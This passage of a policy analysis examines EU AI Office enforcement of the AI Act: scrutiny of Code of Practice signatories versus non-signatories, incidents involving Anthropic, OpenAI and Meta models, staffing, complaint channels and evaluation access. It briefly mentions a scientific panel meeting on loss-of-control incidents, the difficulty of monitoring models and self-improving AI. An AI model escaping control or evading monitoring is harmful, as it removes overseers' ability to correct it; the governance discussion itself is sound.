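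The incidents are stronger evidence against a simple link between signing and scrutiny. Borak mentions incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The reported follow-up questions went to Anthropic and OpenAI, both full signatories, and no report names Meta, which refused to sign, as a recipient. If refusing to sign were the main reason for formal attention, one would expect Meta to have received questions first.

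Other possible explanations don't depend on who signed the Code. Meta may have received a request that nobody reported, or answered the AI Office's questions informally, so the lack of a public request is weak evidence about what the AI Office has done privately. The Commission may also have considered Meta's incident less urgent, since Meta disclosed one compromised target, while Anthropic's model reached three organisations and OpenAI's attack hit a platform used by developers around the world. Or it may have started with the incidents that became public first.

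Virkkunen's remark about close dialogue fits the Commission's original reason for the warning. The AI Office asks more questions when it has less information, and a signatory can more easily keep it informed by sending its Framework and Model Reports. A non-signatory can keep the Office about as well informed by filing a detailed report and answering informal questions. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed and still received formal questions, so a good relationship with the AI Office does not prevent such questions after a serious incident.

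Counting formal requests also leaves out informal scrutiny. A signatory might spend months discussing a Model Report with the AI Office without receiving an Article 91 request, while a non-signatory might receive one request and spend two weeks answering it. By that count, the non-signatory would appear to have faced closer scrutiny, even though the signatory had answered more questions.

It is therefore still plausible that non-signatories *may* face more requests, but the public record does not show that they have. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and its warning covered the whole life of a model. A clearer test would compare the treatment of two similar models, one from a signatory and one from a non-signatory, with no incident to explain a difference.

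### How much the AI Office can check

The AI Office's team for this work is small compared with the companies it supervises. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen puts the Office's total staff at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. The two reports may be counting the same people at different times or in different ways.

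A provider outside the Code makes more work for that team. Signatories' documents follow a common structure, so staff can compare one Model Report with another. A safety case in a company's own format takes longer to read, and its terms may not match anyone else's. The AI Office could respond by asking more questions, as the Commission warned. It could also leave the file until an incident or complaint made it urgent, so a non-signatory with neither would face less scrutiny in the short run. Relying on this would be risky, because the limitation period gives the Commission years to return to the file.

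The AI Office can also learn about a provider's conduct from others. Article 89 gives companies that build on a model the right to complain that its provider has infringed the Act. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for these companies, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. If a non-signatory's report described strict security rules that nobody followed, an employee who knew this could alert the AI Office.

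The scientific panel gives the AI Office expertise, but not full-time inspectors. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models and AI that improves itself. Its alerts can lead to an evaluation under Article 92, so the Office could evaluate a provider over technical concerns even if nobody has complained about the provider and its documentation is in order.

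According to Uuk, the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked the Commission to follow its information requests, where necessary, with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also called for outside verification of companies' claims, including those about computation and evaluation results. This would matter particularly for a non-signatory, because an independent check could confirm that an unfamiliar method works as well as the Code's, or show that the company's safeguards are weaker than its explanation suggested.

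Access alone would not settle every disagreement. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, in which the company counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model could have done the tasks. This is cautious, but an evaluator who counted refusals as failures would get a lower score from the same answers. A non-signatory should explain such choices in its report, or the AI Office may mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in risk.

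Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier labs. The July regulation would let evaluators have the same access as employees, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose. A permanent team would probably need new legislation or the company's consent.
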